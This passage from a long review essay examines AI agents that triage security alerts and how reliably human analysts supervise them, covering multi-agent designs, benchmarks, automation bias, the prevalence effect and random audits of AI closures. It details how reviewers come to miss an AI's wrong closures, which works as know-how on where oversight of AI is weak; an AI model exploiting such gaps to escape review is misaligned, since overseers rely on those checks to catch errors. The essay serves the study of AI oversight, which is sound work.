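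2. *Commit.* The Strategist has to state a verdict, its thesis, and cite the ledger entries that support it.
3. *Challenge.* A second agent, the Adversary, sees the thesis and the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It can argue that the evidence contradicts the thesis, or name a missing piece of evidence that might change it. It cannot run searches.
4. *Judge.* A third agent weighs the thesis and the challenge against the evidence. It either decides the case or orders another round of searching, with a limit of three rounds.

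The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. Closing one requires more, either a positive innocent explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closure. A search that finds nothing does not count as an explanation.

One alert concerned a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes, assessed this as too fast for a person and reported 95% confidence in an attack. The Adversary pointed out that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, that all the logins came from one address inside the network and that none had failed. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

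On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and reached an F1 of 0.958. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18.0% that came from the attack, while the older methods escalated between 8.5% and 14.0%. The stricter standard led AIDA to make about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. Each alert took 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

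### Which part of AIDA does the work

Tsegai and colleagues removed the roles in turn on a subset of 300 alerts to find out which ones mattered. The counts below are calculated from the rates they published.

| Agents in use | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 50 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
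| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and their number roughly tracks what a system costs to run. The Strategist alone achieves most of the full system's performance with less than a fifth of the tokens. Removing the Judge and leaving the decision to the Adversary lowers F1 by more than chance would explain. The other differences from the full system, including the one the Adversary makes, are too small to distinguish from chance with 300 alerts.

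In the full run, the Judge overturned the Strategist on 31 of the 1,247 alerts. Each time, the Strategist had recommended escalating a harmless alert and the Judge correctly closed it, a much better record than self-review had. But the Judge never escalated an attack alert that the Strategist had recommended closing, so the Strategist's first verdicts must have missed the same seven attack alerts as the finished system. Together, the challenge and judgment saved analysts 31 false alarms but caught no additional attack alerts. With GPT-4.1, every case also ended in the first round, so the Judge never used its option to request more evidence.

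The drop from 91 missed alerts to 7 must come from something in the Strategist, most likely its instructions. They describe closing an alert as the riskier decision and recommend different searches if the first ones return little. They also warn that in scanning alerts, the alert's own contents may be the only sign of an attack. Nearly all the attack alerts in the sample come from scanning, and the researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. The few sentences on how to treat missing evidence may have helped more than the whole process of challenge and judgment, but no experiment tested AIDA without the instructions or an older method with them.

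Performance also depends on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.952 on the 300 alerts, but four other downloadable models scored between 0.098 and 0.777 with the same design.

### A two-rule filter scores higher

The attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH are very uniform. Of the 225, 187 come from a rule that fires when a web server reports a certain kind of error, and another 33 from a rule that fires when one source causes such errors repeatedly. No harmless alert in the sample comes from either rule. A filter that escalated those two rules and closed everything else would therefore catch 220 attack alerts, miss five and raise no false alarms:

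- precision: 220 ÷ 220 = 1
- recall: 220 ÷ 225 ≈ 0.978
- F1: 2 × 1 × 0.978 ÷ 1.978 ≈ 0.99

This baseline is calculated from Tsegai and colleagues' table of rules; they do not report it themselves. The table below compares it with the AI systems, again using counts calculated from the published rates.

| System | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
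| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 1 | 0.744 |
| AIDA's first verdicts, before challenge | 7 | 43 | 0.90 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 0.958 |
| Escalate on two web-error rules | 5 | 0 | 0.99 |

This filter is unsuitable for real use because it depends on knowing the answers in advance, and because automated scanners can cause such errors all day on an ordinary public website. But its score shows that this sample cannot distinguish a system that investigates well from one that has learned to distrust a certain type of alert. The score also raises doubt about the labels, since many SOCs would close a lone web error from a scanner as a failed attempt, whereas ALERT-BENCH counts closing it as a missed attack.

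Missing 40% of attack alerts also doesn't mean missing 40% of attacks, because all 225 alerts belong to one staged campaign, and a single good escalation might have been enough to start an investigation. Even CoVe escalated 67 of them. On the other hand, AIDA's few misses included all three alerts from a scan of the network's services and one of the two alerts for an intruder gaining administrator powers. That last alert probably matters more than a hundred web errors, but missing it barely changes a score that counts every alert equally.

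AIDA also ran on a second scenario from the same family of simulations, with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and reached an F1 of 0.927. This is encouraging because the instructions stayed the same, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. The five older methods were not tested on this scenario, so the size of AIDA's advantage there is unknown.

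AIDA's results look weaker when real attacks are rare. It escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, about 1.2%. At that rate, a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, one of them a real attack, would see about 117 false escalations a day. Tsegai and colleagues also report that 99.3% of the alerts AIDA closed were harmless, but in that SOC a system that closed every alert, including the attack, would score 99.99% on the same measure.

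### Smaller checks and better evidence

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides triage by the type of check. One agent decides which of seven workflows apply to an alert, such as those for unusual logins or new accounts. Separate agents carry out the workflows, each with its own test, such as whether two logins were more than 500 miles apart with too little time to travel between them. A final agent combines the results and escalates the alert if any workflow calls for it. A person could check pieces like these much more easily than a verdict on the whole alert.

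On data from working SOCs, CORTEX scored an F1 of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools, but it used nearly six times as many tokens. The reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, which is a little surprising, because escalating whenever any check fails normally produces more false alarms. CORTEX may avoid this by sending each alert only to the workflows that fit it, which would keep the number of checks low. Wei and colleagues give no miss rate. They also say they calculate the false-positive rate on alerts the system judged not to need action, which would make it closer to a rate of wrong closures. The results are therefore hard to compare with AIDA's.

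*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon Web Services, measures the quality of the evidence behind a verdict. The researchers created its 794 cases in test cloud accounts by replaying patterns from 129 past incidents. For each case, security engineers listed the facts that a good investigation should uncover, including facts that were not in the alert. An agent that only restates the alert, a behavior the researchers call "alert parroting", may get the verdict right but earns no credit for new findings.

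Their agent detected 97.1% of attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms, although the figures for each attack type imply a rejection rate of about 69%. They estimate that second-tier analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. At the 73.4% rate, the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would have more than 2,600 false escalations daily. The agent also reached its verdicts on partial evidence, finding no more than 42% of the expected new facts for any attack type.

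In the cases involving malicious files, the available logs covered actions in the cloud account but not what programs did inside a machine, and the agent found only 18% of the expected new facts. It still detected 96% of these attacks, but it rejected only 48% of the false alarms. It seems to have escalated most alerts because it had little evidence. That is safer than closing alerts when a search finds nothing, as the agents in ALERT-BENCH did, but in both cases the verdict reflects a default more than an investigation. A supervisor who graded only the verdicts would have rated the agent's work on the attacks as nearly perfect.

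### What has to come with the alert

Some alerts don't contain enough information for any supervisor to judge them. Tsegai and colleagues looked for attack alerts whose log line was identical to one from harmless activity, apart from the timestamp and process ID. They found three, and AIDA missed all three. Only the surrounding records or outside knowledge could have distinguished them from the harmless activity.

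Supplying surrounding records helps only if they are the right ones. The one attack alert that AIDA missed in the second scenario came from a scanner working through a long list of web addresses. The Strategist searched for the exact address in the alert, which the scanner had requested only once, and found only the alert itself. The Adversary and the Judge looked at the same result and agreed to close the case. A human checking the ledger would have had much the same difficulty, because the evidence in it was accurate and fitted the verdict. The error arose because nobody had searched for everything else the same source requested in those minutes. A SOC could reduce such errors by listing in advance the searches each type of alert requires, so that a checker can notice when one is missing. Someone would have to write and maintain those lists, and they would work best for familiar attacks.

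Facts about the business are harder to supply, and ALERT-BENCH barely tests them because a simulated company has no furniture catalogue and buys no other companies. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving the agents account roles, approved maintenance and change records. This would probably resolve many benign triggers, as the list of machines did for the scheduled scan in Moosmann and colleagues' study, but it would not have helped the SOC whose neighbours installed a tool without telling anyone.

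Logins are hard to judge even with good records. A travel calendar would not settle the late login in the invented intrusion, because an intruder can use a stolen password while its owner is travelling. AIDA correctly closed the mail-server alert, but the evidence for closing it had the same weakness. The Judge relied partly on the absence of failed logins, and an intruder with the right password would have none either.

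## How reliably people check an AI's verdicts

A person can have all the evidence needed to judge an alert and still approve the wrong verdict. The most important test for supervision in pieces is whether checkers notice when an alert was wrongly closed, since nobody else may look at it again. The most direct evidence comes from phishing, in which an attacker tries to trick someone by email into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Employees report suspicious emails to the SOC, and analysts decide which ones are attacks. Phishing should be a favourable case for checking pieces, because much of the evidence is in the email itself.

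### A trial with planted errors

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, describes a trial of an AI agent that Microsoft makes for this work. Microsoft ran the trial itself, with 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- The *control* group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
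- The *aware* group (56) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The *blind* group (59) also saw those emails first, but did not know that an AI had sorted the queue.

The agent had judged every email in the pool correctly, so Bono created errors by reversing verdicts and attaching explanations from similar emails. For example, an attack that impersonated Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each queue contained one attack with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and recognising an attack earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless email.

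| Agent's verdict | Actual email | Analysts wrong, seeing the verdict | Analysts wrong, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Attack | 12% | 18% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious | Attack | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Each analyst judged only one such email, so these rates come from roughly 26 misses among 56 people and 9 among 52, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Wrong "malicious" verdicts made little difference. Bono infers that analysts do not automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. That inference is fair, but both groups misjudged those emails about half the time.

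The agent's verdicts also prevented many mistakes, because analysts who saw them raised far fewer false alarms about harmless emails. Signal detection theory can separate a person's ability to tell attacks from harmless emails from their readiness to call something an attack. Its measure of ability, d′, is z(attacks caught) − z(false alarms), where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the emails that the agent called harmless, the group averages give:

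- without AI: z(83%) − z(35%) ≈ 1.3
- seeing the verdict: z(54%) − z(14%) ≈ 1.2

This rough calculation suggests that the analysts could still tell attacks from harmless activity nearly as well, and had mostly become more reluctant to disagree with the agent. That reluctance is sensible for someone who knows that "not malicious" is right 95% of the time and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, but a supervisor's job is to find the 5% of cases where that verdict is wrong.

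### Whether to review the closures at all

On the original emails, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group, assuming that the agent makes no errors and that analysts review only the emails it calls malicious, which is how the product already works. The gain falls to 3.1 times if a fifth of the emails are attacks, the agent catches 80% of them, and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are right. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from not reviewing the emails the agent has closed.

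Bono concludes that people need not review those emails, because doing so takes a lot of time and analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway. But the same result can support the opposite conclusion. If analysts agree too readily, a SOC could change how they review closures, whereas abandoning the review leaves wrong closures unchecked. The trial's own rates give an idea of what is at stake when the agent catches 80% of attacks. The share of all attacks that analysts would find is:

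- reviewing only what the agent flags: 0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 70%
- also reviewing its closures, with the verdict shown: 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.54 ≈ 81%
- also reviewing its closures, with the verdict hidden: 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.83 ≈ 87%

The control group found 79% without any AI. The difference from the 70% was not statistically significant once Bono adjusted for experience, so the trial does not establish whether skipping the closures lowers protection. Reviewing every closure would take a lot of work, since closures made up 20 of the 25 emails in each queue, and reviewers who could not see the verdict would wrongly flag about a third of the harmless ones.

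Microsoft has an interest in the result, and the synthetic errors may be easier to catch than real ones, because every planted wrong closure was an attack the agent had recognised. Attacks that do fool an AI may also fool people more often, in which case even the control group's 17% is too low. The published times per email also look inconsistent, because the average for all emails is far higher than the separate averages for malicious and harmless emails. This may only be a mistake in the units, but the productivity gains also depend on timing, so they need some caution.

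### Evidence that analysts can check at a glance

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found larger benefits when it tested 148 people on two cloud-security alerts (*SOC Analyst Fatigue*, 2025). Participants who used an AI investigator from the vendor Dropzone AI reached the right conclusion 97% of the time on the first alert and 85% on the second, compared with 68% and 63% for those working by hand. They were also 45% and 61% faster. Participants' reports became less complete from the first alert to the second, by 29% without AI and 16% with it. The Alliance attributes this to fatigue, but the second alert may just have been harder. The study shows how much a mostly correct AI can help analysts, but not how often they notice when it is wrong.

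*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in a university SOC. Two of the researchers worked there as first-tier analysts and built an AI assistant that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts the closing report. In the last few months, six experienced analysts could use it whenever they liked. The researchers compared its drafts with the reports those analysts filed on 108 tickets, the SOC's records of individual cases.

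At first the analysts hardly used the assistant. Its drafts reported its lookup results correctly, but the analysts would not rely on the text, and one insisted on repeating each lookup by hand. The researchers then had ordinary software attach a screenshot of every page the assistant consulted. The language model could not produce those images, so an analyst could confirm a result without repeating the lookup. The assistant handled only three tickets in the four weeks before this change, and 48% of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks of the study.

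The analysts' reports had a median similarity of 96.7% to the AI's drafts, while a report written from scratch scored about 50% because it covered the same incident. The analysts reused at least part of the text on 91% of tickets but kept the AI's verdict on only 67%, so they often accepted its evidence without accepting its judgment. Reuse is also weak evidence of accuracy, because median similarity was 70% under the original instructions and 94% under revised instructions that changed only the drafts' layout.

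Most differences over the verdict arose because the AI or the analyst was uncertain. They disagreed outright on seven tickets, and each time the AI called the activity malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. In one, the AI clearly erred by reporting malware described in the alert's reference material as if it were on the machine. The other six were judgment calls. Five of the seven disagreements were about how much an address's clean reputation should count against a rule that labels its traffic malicious. A screenshot can prove that the reputation is clean, but someone still has to judge how much that matters.

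Banstola and colleagues see such corrections as some reassurance that analysts do not trust the AI too much. In another case, an analyst caught an invented domain name by asking where it came from. But judging from the published counts, the analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts. Given the base rate of benign tickets, all 38 may well have been right, but nobody investigated those tickets independently, so the study cannot show whether these analysts would catch a wrong closure, the error that caused most trouble in Microsoft's trial.

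Other research on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice too readily, also suggests that easy verification matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that explanations reduce this bias when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can otherwise make it worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data and were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Disagreeing with a closure in a SOC also takes extra effort, because the analyst usually has to start an investigation instead of clicking to agree.

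But people do not always defer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and strongest among crowd workers with little reason to care about the answer, which is a good reason not to apply results from the general public directly to security staff. Bono's participants, however, were security analysts doing a familiar task for performance pay, and they still deferred to wrong closures.

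### Rare attacks are easier to miss

Attacks made up a fifth of each queue in Microsoft's trial. They would be far rarer among the cases an AI closes, which should make them harder to notice, because people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things seldom appear. Researchers first documented this *prevalence effect* in tasks such as reading X-rays and screening luggage.

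In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the effect with simulated office email. Each participant handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell faster and faster as attacks became rarer. They describe a "prevalence paradox" in which the more attacks automation removes, the more likely people are to miss those that remain. A triage AI that removed more attacks would therefore be harder to supervise.

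Extra reviewers may not solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them. The majority verdict of seven people missed even more, because voting strengthens whichever answer most people give, right or wrong.

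The same effect limits how much extra reviewers could help on Microsoft's emails. A majority vote among three independent reviewers would cut the miss rate from 17% to about 8% if they could not see the agent's verdict, but only from 46% to 44% if they could. In practice, reviewers who saw the verdict would also share errors, because they would all have read the same misleading explanation.

Epping and colleagues had more success with a different remedy, which they tested on a platform where people label medical images. The platform mixed unlabelled images with feedback images, for which it revealed the correct answer after each judgment. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the unlabelled images. Raising their share of the feedback images from 20% to 50% reduced misses, as did asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. The higher share makes people more willing to report cancer, so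 it also tends to produce more false alarms.

### Scrutiny over months of reviewing

Bono's analysts each reviewed a single queue, but a supervisor may check the same AI every working day. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell over roughly the same months.

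Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean that requests sat longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them. But nobody measured whether the AI's code was improving. If it was, some of the extra approvals and lighter scrutiny would have been reasonable.

Reviewers may not notice that their checks have become shallow. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI that sometimes produced a defect. Participants readily found defects that made an automatic test fail. When the tests passed despite a defect, participants often missed it and remained highly confident, because they had run general checks that could not reveal it. Wrongly closing a security alert usually causes no visible failure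 either.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) judges whether a workload is too great by calculating the share of verdicts that reviewers can check properly. That share is C ÷ (V × L), where C is the reviewers' available time, V is the number of verdicts and L is the time a proper review takes. Two reviewers with six productive hours each have 720 minutes a day. If they have 300 closures to check and a proper check takes ten minutes, they can properly check 720 ÷ 3,000, or 24%. They can still get through all 300 by spending less than two and a half minutes on each, and those reviews would look the same in the records as proper ones.

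Hurried checking may make the AI appear to improve. If V is the number of verdicts, p the share that are wrong, and d the share of errors that reviewers detect, reviewers report V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). Hurrying lowers d, so reported errors fall even though the AI is no better. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends watching for shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate, and for reviews that take no longer when the cases become more complex. It also suggests moving reviewers between tasks and keeping people who benefit from an approval out of the decision.

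More review can also reduce detection if reviewers can dismiss what the AI flags. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models a SOC whose AI flags 98.4% of attacks and whose analysts recognise 90% of those they review. If analysts review every flag, detection falls to 0.984 × 0.90 ≈ 88.5%, although false alarms also fall about twentyfold compared with reviewing 12% of flags. These numbers are assumed, and the model counts an attack as detected if the AI flags it and nobody reviews the alert. Reviewing closures does not carry the same risk, because a mistaken review can waste time or leave an attack undetected but cannot undo a correct detection.

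### Auditing 10,000 closures a day

Most SOCs could review only a sample of an AI's closures. Suppose the AI closes 10,000 alerts a day, two of them wrongly, and reviewers check 300 at random. Each wrong closure has a 3% chance of being in the sample, and the reviewer then has to recognise it. At the miss rates from Microsoft's trial, the daily chance of catching at least one is:

- verdict shown: 1 − (1 − 0.03 × 0.54)² ≈ 3%
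- verdict hidden: 1 − (1 − 0.03 × 0.83)² ≈ 5%

Reviewers would take about 31 days on average to catch their first wrongly closed attack alert if they saw the AI's verdict, and 20 days if they didn't. By then the AI would have wrongly closed about 60 and 40 attack alerts, respectively. Even perfect reviewers would have only a 6% chance of a catch each day, so the sample size limits detection more than the reviewers' mistakes do. The reviewers' true chances are probably lower than estimated here, because attacks were a thousand times more common in the trial than among these closures.

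Hiding the verdict also creates more work, because someone has to resolve every mistaken objection. At the trial's false-alarm rates, reviewers would wrongly object to about 105 harmless closures a day with the verdict hidden, compared with 42 when they can see it. That is roughly 2,100 mistaken objections for each wrong closure found, compared with 1,300.

If 1% of closures were wrong, or 100 a day, a random sample of 300 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no wrong closures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes random audits for AI-run research, calculates that 45 audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 5% of the work is faulty. If only one closure in 5,000 is wrong, the same formula gives about 11,500 audits for a 90% chance, or 38 days of sampling at 300 a day, even if reviewers catch every error they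 see.

Auditing too little can also increase the total workload. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulates a system that lets software decide cases only when recent audits give enough evidence that this is safe. In one data set, raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% lowered the share of cases needing human review from 27.0% to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation. Raising the rate above 10% added more work than it saved. In two other data sets, people had to review nearly every case when audit rates were low.

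A better-chosen sample would help more than a moderately larger one. If the SOC could identify a riskier group of 1,000 closures that included both wrong ones, perhaps those on servers that store passwords, reviewing 300 of them would give a 30% daily chance of catching one with the verdict shown and 44% with it hidden. But if the SOC has misjudged where the risk lies, those reviews will find nothing, so *Comprehension Audits* recommends keeping part of the sample random. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, suggest keeping every case the AI handles alone so that someone can audit it later, and requiring periodic reviews of a sample. They have not yet tested this.

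### Hidden verdicts and planted attacks

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out conditions for effective human review, recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. They can then look at the AI's explanation and reconsider. Their first judgment would be more independent than that of AIDA's separate challenger, which sees the verdict from the start. But they would still depend on the evidence the AI collected, unless someone else chose the searches.

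Reliable checking also requires that reviewers can do the work unaided, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular practice without AI. Even experienced analysts may fall out of practice. One at the university SOC told Banstola and colleagues, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

Planted attacks can show whether reviewers are still paying attention. If the SOC added 15 known attacks to each day's 300 closures, it would have 300 test results after 20 days, enough to estimate the reviewers' catch rate to within about six percentage points. The planted attacks would also raise the share of attacks in the queue from almost zero to about 5%, which should weaken the prevalence effect if reviewers cannot tell which cases are tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes another warning sign, a reviewer who never overrules an AI with a known error rate. But at one error in 5,000,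 a good reviewer could go weeks without a reason to object, so planted attacks would be more informative.

The catch rate applies only to attacks like those the SOC has planted. If the test uses single alerts, each attack must also be recognisable from its alert and supporting records, so the test can't cover an intrusion whose individual steps all look innocent.

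## Joining records and alerts into one attack

When every step of an intrusion looks innocent, investigators can recognise it only by linking the steps. They first join log records to establish what someone did, then join those actions into an attack. AI agents lose a lot of evidence at both stages, and there is a statistical reason why even perfect checks on the pieces could not make up for the loss.

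### Two records that identify the culprit together

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents establish what an intruder did. The researchers reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports on advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that stay in a network for a long time. They generated 16.4 million log records around these attacks, and fewer than 0.07% of the records belong to an attack.

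In one case, modelled on a group known as APT27, a company's web server creates a file called error2.aspx, a web page that could let the intruder run commands. The record of the file's creation identifies the program that created it only by a number. A separate record shows that this number belongs to w3wp.exe, the web server's software. A reviewer who has only the first record can't tell whether the web server or an administrator's editor wrote the file, and one who has only the second sees a web server starting up, which is normal.

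The two records together form a sufficient record set, which Wang and colleagues call a witness. They wrote a rule for each action in an attack, and a set is sufficient if its records satisfy that rule. An agent gets credit for an action if its records contain at least one sufficient set, even if they also contain other records. Of the actions that complete logs can establish, 70.1% need at least two records, and 63.4% have more than one sufficient set.

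Some rules depend on how records relate to each other. One rule tests whether a machine was contacting an outside server at regular intervals. It requires at least three contacts over at least a minute, with the longest gap no more than twice the shortest. One model cited three genuine contacts that failed this rule because the gaps were 8,945 and 2,184 seconds, a ratio of 4.1. Its searches had already returned another set of three that satisfied the rule, with gaps of 4,457 and 3,569 seconds. A person checking the cited records one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

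A piece needs at least as many records as the smallest sufficient record set. With fewer, even an expert cannot judge it from its own material. This minimum is usually small, and a person can easily compare two records. The difficulty is finding the right two among the roughly 183,000 in a typical test case.

### Where agents lose the evidence

Each agent in the benchmark starts with three unverified leads, one from the attack and two from ordinary activity. It searches the logs and submits a report that cites records for every action it claims to have found. Wang and colleagues then apply the same rules to the available logs, the search results and the citations. This gives four counts:

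- N: the actions in the attack
- R: the actions that the available logs can establish
- O: the actions for which the agent's searches returned a sufficient record set
- K: the actions for which its report cites one

The share of the attack that the report documents is then K/N = (R/N) × (O/R) × (K/O). Each factor calls for a different remedy. A low R/N means the organisation needs better logs, a low O/R means the agent needs to search better, and a low K/O means the agent needs to report more of what it found.

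The main tests used eleven models, ten of the attacks and seven logging arrangements. The logs could establish 81.8% of the actions. On average, the agents' searches returned sufficient evidence for 44.3% of those, and their reports cited it for 25.0%, so the reports kept only about 56% of what the searches had found:

- average of the eleven models: 0.818 × 0.443 × 0.564 ≈ 20%
- GPT-6 Astra, the best of them: 0.818 × 0.755 × 0.638 ≈ 39%

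Four older models pull the average down because each cited enough evidence for fewer than 10% of the actions that the logs could establish. The stronger agents were clearly useful. With complete logs, looking up the three leads returned enough evidence for 16.4% of those actions, while GPT-6 Astra's investigation returned enough for 80.3%.

The agents did much worse when they had to join records. When one record was enough to establish an action, their reports cited it 42.8% of the time. When an action needed two complementary records, the reports cited both 11.6% of the time. The two groups contain different actions, so the number of records may not fully explain the gap. Only one action needed four records. The agents' searches returned all four in each of 55 investigations, but only two of the reports cited a complete set.

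A supervisor who works from the report can check only what is in it, although a missing citation doesn't prove that the agent misunderstood the evidence. Checking records one at a time would also give too much credit. When Wang and colleagues gave credit for citing any one relevant record, GPT-5.5's coverage rose from 41.4% to 50.7%. For the extra 9.3% of actions, the report cited relevant evidence, but not enough to establish what had happened.

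Links between actions were rarer still. The benchmark lists pairs of actions in which one came before the other, and the logs had enough evidence to establish 208 of these links across the test cases. GPT-6 Astra's reports contained 24 of them, all with sufficient evidence, and 14 of those came from a single attack. The agent may have drawn other valid links that are not on the list. But a supervisor who checked only these 24 links would have found no errors and would not have known that the reports lacked the other 184.

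### Equal totals, different actions

One comparison in the benchmark shows how misleading a total can be. Wang and colleagues ran the agents once with complete logs and once with only the records collected on the computers themselves, leaving out separate network logs. They then looked at 41 actions that both sets of logs could establish. With eleven models, that makes 451 chances to document an action:

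- complete logs: 124 documented, or 27.5%
- computer records only: 117 documented, or 25.9%

From these percentages alone, a manager would underestimate how much losing the network logs mattered. The second set of reports documented only 80 of the original 124. The other 44 (35.5%) were missing, and there were 37 new ones. For 32 of the 44, the agent's searches no longer returned enough evidence. For the other 12, the searches returned enough, but the report left some of it out.

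For the people responding to an attack, adding one part of it to a report doesn't make up for dropping another. If a report on the invented intrusion adds the backup change but drops the service account, the responders may restore the backups and leave the intruder with a working account.

The missing network logs may not be the main cause. Each figure comes from a single run per agent and case, and nobody measured how much an agent's results vary when it repeats an investigation. In another comparison, Wang and colleagues removed only ordinary background records, and the reports still lost 21 of 81 previously documented actions, or 26%. Much of the 35.5% could therefore be normal variation between runs. That would still be a problem, because an agent would be documenting a different part of the same attack each time. The two sets of reports together documented 161 of the 451 actions, or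 36%, so a second investigation may partly help by documenting actions the first missed, even if its total is no higher.

### The right steps in the wrong order

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DiagChain*, examined where agents go wrong when they try to assemble a whole attack. They took 23 attacks from public data sets and made three versions of each, with increasing amounts of irrelevant activity. The resulting 69 cases contain 849 steps. Liu and colleagues scored six model configurations on five measures:

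- *Retrieval coverage* is the share of steps for which the agent saw at least one supporting record.
- *Grouping* measures whether it kept the records of one step together and those of different steps apart.
- *Ordering* is the share of pairs of steps that it put in the right order.
- *Grounding* measures how closely the records it cited for a step match the correct ones.
- *Attribution gap* is the share of relevant records that it saw but left out of its final account.

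The best configuration reconstructed only 39.6% of the steps without failing at any stage. Smaller models mostly failed to use evidence they had seen. Llama 4 Scout, for instance, saw 72% of the relevant records but cited only 34% in its steps. Larger models used more of the evidence they saw, and their steps more often failed because the order was wrong.

That is a little surprising, since GPT-5.5 ordered about 90% of pairs correctly even in long attacks. It probably happens because each step in a sixteen-step attack belongs to fifteen pairs. If each pair independently has a 90% chance of being right, all fifteen will be right only about 21% of the time (0.9^15).

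When Liu and colleagues allowed an agent more than 15 turns, it saw evidence for more steps, but its ordering became less stable and it left out just as much. Keeping a running draft of the attack helped more. In a small test on 12 cases, they had one model keep such a draft, cite records for each step and review unsupported steps before submitting. Its ordering score rose from 0.76 to 0.94 and its attribution gap fell from 31% to 5%, although retrieval coverage and grouping got slightly worse. A draft like this would also give a human supervisor something to check besides isolated verdicts.

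Most of the correct orderings in *DiagChain* reflect time rather than cause, so ordinary software could sort many of the steps if their timestamps were reliable. Establishing what caused what is harder. *CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to compare reconstructions of 450 cases with references. The highest scores were 0.89 for describing single steps correctly and 0.65 for getting the order and causes right. The gap is only a rough measure of the added difficulty, because the scores depend on the AI judge and 318 of the cases have just one step.

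In one example from the same benchmark, a Python program started a command shell, which then ran two commands, one to adjust the terminal and one to make a script executable. The agent system AgentVerse named the right programs but got the causes wrong. It claimed that Python ran the terminal command directly and that this command led to the change in the script. Someone who checked only whether each program had run would have approved every part of this account. The mistake matters because responders use the causes to decide what to remove.

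### Ten weak signals

Even if agents get better at finding and ordering evidence, flawless checkers will still lose information if each passes on only a verdict. Engineers have studied this loss for decades as decentralised detection. *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007) describes local sensors that process their observations before sending data to a fusion centre, which makes the decision, and includes intruder detection as an example. The theory began with *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981). Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, credits Tenney and Sandell with proving that, if the observations are independent, each sensor can do no better than compare its evidence with a threshold.

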